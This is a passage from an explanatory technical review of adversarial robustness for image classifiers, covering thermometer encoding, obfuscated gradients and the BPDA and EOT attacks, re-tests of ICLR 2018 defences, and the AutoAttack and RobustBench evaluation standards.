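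On MNIST the gain is 0.72 points, and little of it is specific to thermometer codes. The 94.30% in Buckman and colleagues' abstract is the one-hot network's score, and plain quantising scored 94.23%. With 10,000 test images, chance can move a score near 94% by about a quarter of a point, so these results don't show which of the three methods is best. In his slides, Goodfellow asked the audience to stop caring about MNIST.

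On the colour datasets, the choice of code did affect accuracy. One-hot networks scored 67.83% on CIFAR-10 and 87.34% on SVHN, well below thermometer codes on both. Quantising scored 42.09% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the baseline. With training on a mixture of clean and attacked images, the encoding raised white-box accuracy on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, from 6.02% to 26.85%, which Goodfellow described as "still very broken".

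Combining thermometer encoding with adversarial training gave higher clean accuracy than the baseline on all three datasets in the table. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy of 89.88% was still below the 94.29% of a plain network with ordinary training. The encoding barely reduced accuracy, since an encoded network with ordinary training scored 94.22%. The encoded networks also learned faster than the baseline in training steps and, on CIFAR-10, in hours.

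The group also tested encoded networks with no adversarial training at all:

| Dataset | Plain network, white-box | Thermometer network, white-box |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.66% | 50.50% |
| SVHN | 6.99% | 56.37% |

The encoding alone thus appeared to match the published result of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with no extra computation during training. On MNIST, where the budget spans several levels, it gave no protection. Oddly, the encoded network on CIFAR-10 scored 48.50% against a single attack step and 50.50% against seven, so the longer attack did slightly less damage.

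### Transferred images

Under transfer attacks from an adversarially trained plain network, the thermometer network scored 67.96% on CIFAR-10 and 48.67% on SVHN. These scores are 11 and 46 points lower, respectively, than its white-box scores.

A white-box attacker can ignore the weights and submit transferred images. The encoded networks' true white-box accuracy therefore can't exceed 67.96% on CIFAR-10 or 48.67% on SVHN, regardless of the accuracy measured under LS-PGA. The SVHN baseline also scored lower under transfer (46.77%) than under PGD (59.63%). If each SVHN network is judged by its lowest score, the encoding's advantage shrinks from 35 points to 1.9.

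In the original CIFAR-10 table, the replicated baseline has the same two transfer scores as the network of Mądry and colleagues, 85.60% and 67.0%. Mądry and colleagues published both numbers for their own, wider network against single-step FGSM images. Buckman and colleagues probably copied them, but tested their thermometer network against seven-step attacks. The one-point difference between 67.0% and 67.96% is therefore not a fair measure of what the encoding adds.

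Another pair of scores in the same table is a better guide, because the group appears to have measured both itself. Against images transferred from an adversarially trained one-hot network, the baseline scored 50.09% and the thermometer network 67.43%. This is evidence of an advantage against such images on CIFAR-10, though it comes from one source network. Against images from an adversarially trained thermometer network, the gap was smaller, 71.03% to 77.68%.

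Goodfellow didn't hide the weakness. Among the caveats in his talk was "only small improvement" on transfer attacks.

### Changing the number of levels

If the protection came from small changes being absorbed within a level, wider levels should protect better. Suppose pixel values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 4 levels, a budget of 0.031 could push about 19% of them across a boundary, and with 16 levels about 93%. Buckman and colleagues expected fewer levels to give more robustness and lower clean accuracy, and they tested this on CIFAR-10 with adversarially trained networks:

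| Levels | Clean | White-box | Transfer, adversarially trained source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.47% | 61.88% | 72.96% |
| 8 | 85.17% | 67.23% | 71.11% |
| 16 | 89.88% | 79.16% | 67.96% |
| 32 | 90.30% | 72.91% | 59.32% |
| 64 | 89.95% | 69.37% | 51.82% |

The paper describes the results as expected. Transfer scores do fall steadily as the number of levels increases, but white-box scores rise up to 16 levels and then fall. The headline figure of 79.16% comes from the 16-level setting, whose white-box score is six points above the next best. With 4 levels, the network scored 17 points lower than with 16 under white-box attack but 5 points higher under transfer attack, so which setting looks safer depends on the attack.

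The same comparison on MNIST used networks trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images. White-box accuracy rose slightly with the number of levels, from 92.62% with 4 levels to 94.62% with 64.

On CIFAR-10, training the 16-level thermometer network on a mixture raised its clean accuracy to 92.32% and lowered its white-box accuracy to 65.67%.

### What the designers concluded

Buckman and colleagues concluded that combining thermometer encoding with adversarial training makes networks less vulnerable and much less linear. To support the second claim, they plotted the network's output along a line from an original image through its adversarial version. On MNIST, the plain network's output followed a few straight segments, while the encoded network's output was jagged. These plots are good evidence that the encoding changes the shape of the function, but they don't show that this change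 made the attacks fail, because a jagged function is also harder for a gradient-based attack to search.

The group checked whether LS-PGA ran for enough steps. On a randomly chosen MNIST image, the loss stopped rising by about step 40, the number of steps used in the tests. Changing the step size from 0.001 to 1, or leaving the temperature fixed, also made little difference to the MNIST results. These checks support the attack on MNIST, where the encoding brought the smallest gain, but they provide little evidence about the 7-step attack on CIFAR-10 or the 10-step attack on SVHN, where the gains were large.

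The designers also trained MNIST networks with a budget of 0.3 and then attacked them with larger budgets. The encoded networks were very robust up to 0.3, but their accuracy collapsed immediately beyond it, while the plain network kept some of its accuracy. They attribute the collapse to the same nonlinearity that helped the network within the budget. In the ten-level example, a background pixel raised to 0.3 loses only w₁ and w₂, which training should hold at zero. At 0.31 it also loses w₃, and when images are nearly pure black and white, training does very little to limit the size of w₃.

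## Why did the reported gains disappear when the attack was adapted?

The original tests used attacks that could not get a useful gradient from the defended network, so they missed adversarial images. Athalye and colleagues repeated the tests with attacks adapted to each defence. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training fell from about 80% to 30%, below the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone.

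### Three ways to lose the gradient

Training can cause gradient masking if the network learns weights that make its gradients point the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a defence's design makes inevitable, and they describe three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. Rounding and thermometer encoding both cause them, and numerical instability can too.

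Defences that make random choices while classifying produce stochastic gradients. The attacker computes a gradient for one set of choices, and the defence then classifies the image using a different set.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that run a network many times, feeding each output into the next run. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the runs. With 3,000 runs, slopes of 0.9 multiply to a number with 137 zeros after the decimal point, which the arithmetic normally used for neural networks rounds to zero, while slopes of 1.1 multiply to a number too large to store.

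### Getting a gradient through a rounding step

In a simple example, a single pixel has the value 0.62, the attacker can change it by at most 0.1, and the transformation g rounds pixel values to the nearest tenth. The attacker wants to raise the loss, which for simplicity is the square of the value v that reaches the network, L(v) = v².

By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to the pixel is

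$$\frac{d}{dx} L(g(x)) = L'(g(x)) \cdot g'(x)$$

The first factor is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The second is zero, because moving the pixel from 0.62 to 0.63 still gives 0.6 after rounding. The product is therefore zero and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged, although a value of 0.66 is within the budget and would raise the loss.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) replaces the factor that causes the trouble. Many input transformations return an image close to the one they receive, so g(x) ≈ x. The function that returns x unchanged has a slope of 1, and the attacker uses this slope in place of the real one. For a whole image x̂, this gives

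$$\nabla_x L(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_v L(v)\Big|_{v=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker transforms the image, computes the network's gradient at the transformed image, and applies that gradient to the original. With steps of 0.02, the pixel moves as follows:

| Step | Pixel | After rounding | Loss | True slope | BPDA slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 | 1.2 |
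| 2 | 0.66 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0 | 1.4 |

The first step achieves nothing by itself, but it brings the pixel closer to the point where the rounded value jumps.

Treating the transformation's slope as 1 is only an approximation, because a function can stay close to x and still have a slope far from 1. Rounding, for example, has a slope of 0 at almost every point. But over several levels the rounded value rises as fast as the pixel value, so a slope of 1 is right on average. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because each step is slightly inaccurate.

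The method also works for a layer anywhere in the network, and for layers whose output isn't close to their input. The attacker needs a differentiable approximation of the layer, which replaces the real layer only on the backward pass. An attacker who used the approximation on both passes would be attacking a different network, and might find a change to the image that the real transformation removes. When Athalye and colleagues tried using it on both passes, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against PixelDefend, a defence that rebuilds each image with a generative model.

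### Averaging over random choices

Against a random transformation t, a change that works for one draw may fail on the next. The attacker should therefore raise the average loss over all the draws the defence might make. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) does this by exchanging the gradient and the average:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(\theta, t(x), y)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x L(\theta, t(x), y)\big]$$

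If there are finitely many transformations, the average on the left is a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. An attacker can estimate the right-hand side by drawing k transformations at each step, computing the gradient through each, and taking the mean.

Suppose a defence chooses at random between two equally likely transformations, and the slope of the loss with respect to one pixel's brightness is +3 under the first and −1 under the second. The average slope is +1, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. An attack that samples only one transformation per step moves the pixel the wrong way half the time.

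*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced EOT to make adversarial images that still work when the angle or viewpoint changes. Researchers later used it against defences, and it is now a routine check. For example, *Robust Feature Inference* (2023), which proposes a test-time defence, includes a 40-step EOT attack at 8/255 in its CIFAR-10 tests.

BPDA and EOT are easy to combine. If a transformation is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker averages gradients over random draws of the transformation (EOT) and uses an approximate gradient for each draw (BPDA).

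Athalye and colleagues give another way to attack defences that cause vanishing or exploding gradients. Suppose the defence runs a long loop g that turns any input into a "cleaned" image. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop does not change, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker can then search over z instead of over pixels, and the gradient only has to pass through h and the classifier, not through the loop.

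### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defences from ICLR 2018, leaving out two with mathematical proofs of robustness and one that claimed only black-box security. They tested each defence on a dataset and at a perturbation budget that its designers had used, and skipped MNIST when a paper also used a harder dataset. Each attack ran until the search stopped improving, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. For the defences built for ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the attacks had to make the network return one particular wrong label, which is harder than causing any error.

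Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues report that they circumvented six of these completely and one partially. The table gives the accuracy of each defence without adversarial training.

| Defence | Gradient problem | Dataset and budget | Accuracy under adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 5% |
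| Five image transformations | shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet, 0.005 (ℓ2, per pixel) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet, 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | MNIST, 0.005 (ℓ2, per pixel) | 55% |

The remaining two defences were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not meaningfully lower the accuracy claimed for them.

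The count of seven is slightly unfair because it includes the local intrinsic dimensionality method, which detects unusual distances between an image and its neighbours. Its designers said they did not intend it as a defence. Without it, six of eight papers relied on the effect.

Small changes to the attack were sometimes enough to defeat a defence. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off parts of the network, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used an iterative attack, averaged ten gradients at every step and fixed a numerical fault, which brought accuracy to 0%.

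Defense-GAN held out best against the adapted attacks. Athalye and colleagues searched among the generator's own outputs and found adversarial images there, with changes about 1.5 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended network. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave these images unchanged and misclassify them. The real version finds the closest image only approximately, so it changed them slightly, which made the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images. Defense-GAN's resistance on the other 55% probably comes more from its imprecise search than from the idea behind it.

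### Thermometer encoding re-tested

For the encoding, the attacker needs a smooth function that resembles a staircase of 0s and 1s. With K levels, digit k of the code as Athalye and colleagues write it is 1 when x is greater than k/K. Their stand-in is

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/K,\; 0),\; 1\big)$$

With ten levels and a pixel value of 0.66, the real code is 1111110000. The stand-in gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding each of these up to a whole number recovers the code. (The paper says to round down, which would turn every digit into 0 and must be a slip.)

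The values are not close to the real ones, but the attack uses only their slopes. The slope is 1 for each of the six digits that are on and 0 for the four that are off, so the attacker adds up the network's gradients for those six digits and uses the sum as the pixel's gradient. Unlike the LS-PGA attack of Buckman and colleagues, BPDA changes the pixel itself, so the network always receives a valid code.

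| CIFAR-10 network | Under LS-PGA, ε = 0.031 | Under BPDA, ε = 0.015 | Under BPDA, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer, ordinary training | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| Thermometer, adversarial training | 80% | not reported | 30% |
| Plain, adversarial training | does not apply | does not apply | 47% (PGD) |

On its own, then, the encoding gave no measurable protection, and an attack with half the budget was enough to show it.

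With adversarial training, the encoded network kept some robustness but scored 17 points below the plain network. Network size may explain part of that gap, but the encoded network also scored about 12 points below the narrower plain baseline of Buckman and colleagues (41.78%).

Athalye and colleagues attribute the lost gains to the attack used in training. The network had trained only on images that LS-PGA could find, so it had not learned to resist stronger ones. The re-test doesn't show whether the encoding itself does any harm. Training an encoded network against BPDA would separate the encoding's effect from that of the weak training attack.

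Buckman and colleagues had not released complete source code at the time of the re-test, so the attackers reimplemented the defence. Their version also scored 80% against LS-PGA, which is good evidence that it was faithful to the original. Their attacks ran for at least 100 steps, whereas the original CIFAR-10 test used seven. Some of the drop from 80% to 30% may come from the longer search rather than the better gradient.

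Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) broke the encoding in a different way in *Stochastic Substitute Training*. They assumed an attacker who can send images to the network and read its raw class scores, but who doesn't know its weights or even that it has a defence. The attacker makes many copies of the images to be altered, adds different amounts of random noise to them, and records the network's scores. The attacker then trains a second, ordinary network to reproduce those scores. Because the second network has usable gradients, the attacker can use it to compute adversarial images and check each one against the real network. Hashemi and colleagues report that small changes were enough to fool thermometer-encoded networks on CIFAR-10. Their attack looks for the smallest change that works instead of keeping to a fixed budget, so it doesn't give an accuracy to compare with the 30%. But it uses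 no gradients from the encoded network, and its success is hard to explain unless adversarial images lay close to the originals all along.

### Image transformations, random resizing and PixelDefend

The other input transformations failed in much the same way, and in each case the designers had argued that a stronger attack would be impractical.

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tried five transformations on ImageNet:

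- cropping the picture at random and rescaling the crops
- reducing each colour value to 3 bits
- JPEG compression
- total variance minimisation, which keeps a random selection of pixels and rebuilds the smoothest picture that fits them
- image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs

They argued that a strong transformation should be random and non-differentiable. They said median filtering would probably be weak because backpropagation can pass through it. They also listed an attacker's access to gradients as a drawback of adversarial training. After the re-tests, this access looks like a strength, because it lets a tester find out how robust the network really is.

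The best of the five transformations kept over 60% accuracy under the original attacks, at the smallest perturbation budget Guo and colleagues considered. Athalye and colleagues used EOT against the random crops, and BPDA, treating the transformation's slope as 1, against colour reduction and JPEG compression. They had to combine the two methods against total variance minimisation and quilting. At the same budget, accuracy under the strongest defence fell to 0%, and every attack produced the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

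This attacker knew more than the one in the tests of Guo and colleagues, who had at most the network's weights and did not know about the transformation. The difference gives some reason to question the result for quilting, which may be stronger if the attacker lacks the details of the process. But Guo and colleagues set out to build defences that would still work when the attacker knows something about them, and they did not test this.

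Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resized each 299 × 299 picture to a random size of up to 330 and padded it with zeros, at a random position, to 331 × 331. This gives 12,528 possible patterns. In early tests, a strong iterative attack cut one network's accuracy to 0% without the random layers but only to 96.9% with them, because the attack had tuned its changes to a single size and position.

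That attacker did not know about the random layers. When an attacker knew about them and attacked a small fixed set of patterns at once, accuracy fell to 32.8%. Xie and colleagues wrote that considering all the patterns would be "computationally impossible" and that such an attack might not converge.

EOT can estimate the average gradient fairly from a few new random patterns at each step, without using all 12,528. The earlier attacks, which used a single pattern or a fixed set, had failed because they overfitted to the patterns they used. With EOT, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues counted an image as broken only if the defence misclassified it in all ten out of ten trials.

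PixelDefend (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) is a reconstruction defence based on the observation that a PixelCNN, a network trained to estimate how likely each pixel value is given the pixels before it, assigns low probability to adversarial images. The defence goes through the image one value at a time and replaces each with the most probable value within a small distance of the original. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the PixelCNN runs 3,072 times, with each result feeding into later ones. Song and colleagues reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 32% to 70% under their strongest attack. For an ordinarily trained classifier at a budget of 0.031, they reported 46%.

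Song and colleagues had dismissed an attack through the whole system because of its vanishing gradients and the computation it required. BPDA avoids the 3,072-step calculation on the backward pass, and Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce accuracy from 46% to 9%. They used a newer version of the PixelCNN, so the system was not identical to the original. They also argue that the time an attack takes should not count in a defence's favour, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

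Four of the seven papers proposed combining their method with adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues report results for two of these combinations. Thermometer encoding made adversarial training worse. PixelDefend added no robustness to it, although its designers had expected the two to work especially well together. Athalye and colleagues re-tested random resizing and the transformations of Guo and colleagues only without adversarial training. Xie and colleagues' combination of random resizing and adversarial training had come second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition, scoring 0.924 against 0.773 for adversarial training without the random layers. The re-test does not show how much of that advantage would remain under EOT.

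### Five warning signs

The designers could have suspected some of this from their own results. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a test has failed to find adversarial images that exist:

1. One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. The iterative attack has probably got stuck.
2. Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
3. Attacks with no limit on the change still fail on some images. With no limit, accuracy should reach zero.
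4. Random search finds adversarial images where the gradient attack finds none. They suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
5. A larger budget brings no more success.

The thermometer tables show the second sign. Accuracy on SVHN was 94.77% under white-box attack but 48.67% against transferred images, so LS-PGA had missed adversarial images for at least 46% of the test set. Athalye and colleagues cited the smaller gap on CIFAR-10 as evidence of shattered gradients. The MNIST results do not show this sign.

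Which attack does more damage also depends on the number of levels. On CIFAR-10, transferred images did more damage than LS-PGA at 16, 32 and 64 levels, by 11, 14 and 18 points, but less at 4 and 8 levels. The results at 4 and 8 levels don't rule out gradient masking there, because an encoding with 4 levels blocks the gradient as completely as one with 64.

The plain SVHN baseline has the same problem (59.63% against 46.77%), even though it has no encoding and PGD could use its gradients directly. Either ten steps of PGD were too few, or adversarial training had caused gradient masking. Either way, the white-box score is too high, and the gain reported for SVHN is the difference between two unreliable numbers. Athalye and colleagues re-tested thermometer encoding only on CIFAR-10, so their results don't show its true accuracy on SVHN.

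The encoded CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training shows a weaker hint of the first sign, since it lost slightly less accuracy to seven attack steps than to one. The tables can't be used to check the remaining three signs, because they include no random search and use only one budget per dataset. Only the separate MNIST test with larger budgets bears on the fifth sign, and accuracy collapsed in that test, as it should.

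Defense-GAN showed the third sign. Its designers' own attack could change an image by any amount, yet it fooled the most vulnerable version on only 30% of images and the strongest on under 5%.

A defence that shows none of the signs may still be masking its gradients. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) found that black-box attacks did less damage to its CIFAR-10 models than white-box attacks, and concluded that the models do not mask their gradients. The result supports that conclusion but does not prove it, because the black-box images came from two source models, and a white-box attack can do more damage than both sets and still miss many adversarial images. Athalye and colleagues warn that their list of signs may not cover every case. They ask designers to attack the finished defence with full knowledge of how it works, and to design a new attack whenever the defence changes.

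## What do AutoAttack and RobustBench standardise, and which defences do they leave out?

AutoAttack standardises the attack by running the same four attacks with the same settings on every network, so the tester has nothing to tune. Croce and Hein built it because designers who tested their own defences kept overestimating their robustness, even when they tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, also fixes the datasets, the perturbation budgets and the kinds of network. Its rules exclude most of the input transformations described so far, including thermometer encoding, ME-Net and Defense-GAN, because its creators don't trust a fixed attack to find the weaknesses of such defences.

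### The four attacks

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD that repair known faults in it, including its fixed step size. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with steps of twice the budget, long enough to carry a pixel from one edge of its permitted range to the other, and shortens them as it goes. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since. After halving, it returns to the best image found so far. This lets the attack explore widely at first and later search closely around its best result. Using the same loss, APGD lowered accuracy more than the best of six versions of ordinary PGD on 32 of the 43 models with ℓ∞ training.

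That loss, cross-entropy, is PGD's other weak point, because its gradient shrinks as the network's probability for the true class approaches 1. Suppose a network gives three classes the raw scores 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is the true one. The network's probability for that class is 87%, and the gradient is usable. If the designer multiplies every score by 100, the network returns the same labels, but the computer rounds the probability to 1 and the gradient to zero, so PGD fails and the network looks robust.

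Croce and Hein's second version of APGD therefore uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the true class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. The loss is positive only when the network gives a wrong label. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one wrong class at a time and tries nine, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. The choice of loss can decide the result. One CIFAR-10 network in the study kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 0% with DLR.

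FAB, the third attack, searches for the smallest change that causes an error instead of the highest loss within the budget. It treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat and moves the image towards it. The attack succeeds if the change it finds fits the budget.

Square Attack uses no gradients. It sends up to 5,000 randomly altered versions of an image to the network and keeps the changes that move the class scores towards a misclassification. It is therefore the only one of AutoAttack's four attacks that can work when a defence hides its gradients completely.

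### The worst result for each image

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. In this invented example, each cell gives the network's label after the attack:

| Image | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 3 | correct | wrong | correct | correct | wrong |
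| 4 | correct | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Robust accuracy | 80% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Accuracy averages 75% across the four attacks and is 60% under the strongest single attack, but adversarial versions exist for three of the five images, so robust accuracy is at most 40%. To save time, RobustBench runs the attacks in sequence and drops each image once an attack has broken it. In this example, APGD with cross-entropy would try five images, APGD with DLR four, and FAB and Square Attack three each.

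*Bilateral Adversarial Training* concluded that its networks did not mask their gradients, but they show the effect on real data. One was reported to have a robust accuracy of 58.6% on CIFAR-10. APGD with cross-entropy gave 59.09%, which seemed to confirm that figure, but APGD with DLR gave 33.61%. FAB gave 31.19%, Square Attack 64.22%, and the four attacks together 29.35%.

### How far the published figures fell

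Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent conference papers. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the original, which came from a test with 180 restarts. The comparison is somewhat noisy because some papers had used only part of the test set and Croce and Hein had to retrain some models themselves, but neither is likely to explain drops of 30 points.

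Plain adversarial training lost little robust accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the network of Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and TRADES fell from 56.43% to 53.08%. Several defences with higher reported accuracy than both ended up below both, including one that fell from 68.7% to 36.45%.

The common test also helps assess whether TRADES owed its lead to its new objective. The network that Rice and colleagues trained with the older objective and early stopping scored 53.42%, about the same as TRADES. But according to RobustBench, it was twice as wide as the TRADES network, so this is still not quite an equal comparison of the two objectives.

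On MNIST, Square Attack lowered accuracy at least as much as any of the gradient attacks on all nine models tested. Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign of gradient masking, which suggests that adversarial training masks gradients to some extent on this dataset. The result may be partly because AutoAttack runs APGD with cross-entropy only once per image. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, that run left accuracy at 90.57%, while their own PGD with 20 restarts had lowered it to 89.3%. Square Attack still lowered it further, to 88.56%.

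### What RobustBench fixes

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 also has an ℓ2 leaderboard with a budget of 0.5. MNIST and SVHN have no leaderboard. Croce and Hein's study of AutoAttack included MNIST but not SVHN, so neither paper has results to compare with those for thermometer encoding on SVHN.

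To enter the RobustBench leaderboard, designers must have a public paper and submit their trained network, which the maintainers test with AutoAttack. An entry without the network can appear temporarily, marked as unverified. The leaderboard also marks entries that used extra training data. Many of the networks can be downloaded, so anyone can attack them again.

*VanillaBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares robust networks with ordinary ones, calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind. It objects that RobustBench includes no undefended networks, so readers can't see how much a defence reduces clean accuracy. An early CIFAR-10 list did include one, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The objection still holds, because one network can't be the reference for dozens of different architectures.

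### Three rules that exclude most transformations

A classifier has to satisfy three conditions to enter:

| Condition | Why a standard attack struggles otherwise | Examples named by Croce and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero | Attacks without gradients are weaker, and BPDA needs a stand-in chosen for each defence | Thermometer encoding; the transformations of Guo and colleagues |
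| It makes no random choices when classifying | Gradients become noisy, and averaging them with EOT is not always enough | ME-Net |
| It runs no optimisation loop when classifying | Backpropagation through the loop is very difficult or very expensive | Defense-GAN |

Randomness also makes robust accuracy harder to define. If a network labels the same altered image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, a tester has to decide how many errors count as a failure.

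Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. The current RobustBench documentation exempts defences with provable guarantees. The designers admit that the rules could bias the leaderboard and say they will lift the rules once there is a reliable standard test for the excluded defences.

The rules exclude most of the transformations in earlier sections. Reducing colours to 3 bits and JPEG compression both round values, so their gradients are zero. Random cropping, random resizing and padding, and adding fresh noise are not deterministic. Total variance minimisation breaks two rules because it picks pixels at random and then solves an optimisation problem. A fixed blur or median filter would qualify, because it is deterministic and backpropagation can pass through it. A designer could therefore enter an adversarially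 trained network with a fixed filter in front, but adding noise before the filter would disqualify it.

Most input transformations are ineligible for the RobustBench leaderboard, so their absence from it is not evidence that they failed. Their designers also have no standard score to cite.

Croce and Hein tried to extend AutoAttack to random defences. They averaged 20 gradients at each step of APGD, judged each change in Square Attack by its average effect over 20 runs, and left out FAB because its images lie so close to the decision boundary that a slightly different random draw makes them fail. All nine results were below the published figures, seven of them by more than 10 points. A modified standard test can therefore expose exaggerated claims about random defences, but passing it doesn't show that a defence is robust.

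### The leaderboard in 2026

In early April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. It is an adversarially trained network with no input transformation, and its training used 300 million generated images. It comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who studied how robustness grows with network size, the amount of training data and the quality of generated images.

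The leaderboard has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the best known robust accuracy, the lowest figure that any attack has produced. The two figures are the same for the leading entry. The second entry, MeanSparse, is the same network with an added operator that removes small variations in its internal features. A similar pair leads RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, where the original network comes from Wang and colleagues.

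| Dataset | Network | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | With MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | With MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse met all of RobustBench's entry rules, and under AutoAttack its operator appears to add 1.6 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100. An attack adapted to the operator, which combines APGD with BPDA, removes both gains. The remaining differences are too small to show that the operator does harm, but they give no sign that it helps. Thermometer encoding had a larger apparent gain, which also disappeared under an adapted attack.

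Of the 38 entries on the CIFAR-100 list, four have a best known accuracy below their AutoAttack score. Apart from MeanSparse's, the drops are 0.11 points or less and come from more general methods, namely the newer attack MALT and an automatically tuned version of AutoAttack. The two figures agree for the other 34 entries, which may mean that stronger attacks failed or that nobody has tried one.

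### Can a fixed test replace an adaptive attack?

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, using only existing techniques. Nearly all the defences had already faced attacks that their designers described as adaptive, but the designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without asking whether it suited their own. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and the paper concludes that the design of adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

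They also found that many of the defences that were combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. They blame the weak attacks used in training, as Athalye and colleagues had for thermometer encoding.

The maintainers of RobustBench accept much of this. They write that adaptive evaluations are "very time-consuming and cannot be standardized", so they restrict entries to networks that a fixed attack can evaluate accurately enough. They also invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, and publish the results in the "best known" column. The disagreement is therefore only about how far to trust a fixed attack on a network that satisfies the three rules.

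The evidence supports using the fixed test on plain adversarially trained networks. When Croce and colleagues compared the strongest attacks anyone had run on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the best two differed by only 0.03 points. The test is less reliable when a designer adds a component that disturbs the gradients, even one that stays within the rules. MeanSparse is a mild case. A more serious case is a network with an unusual activation function, whose published accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.50% under AutoAttack and to 7.40% when Square Attack ran with 30 restarts instead of one. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

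Croce and colleagues criticised an earlier site, RobustML, for relying entirely on attacks submitted by outsiders, which came too rarely. RobustBench relies on them less because it has an AutoAttack score for every entry, and its maintainers run their own adaptive attacks when the warning appears. One of these attacks produced the 7.40% figure. For entries that raise no warning, RobustBench still relies largely on designers and outside researchers to try stronger attacks.

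*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automates part of the work by having a program choose a combination of AutoAttack's components. The resulting test can be stronger or need less computation. A person must still notice when a new defence has a step with no gradient and find a suitable substitute for that step.

### Testing at more than one budget

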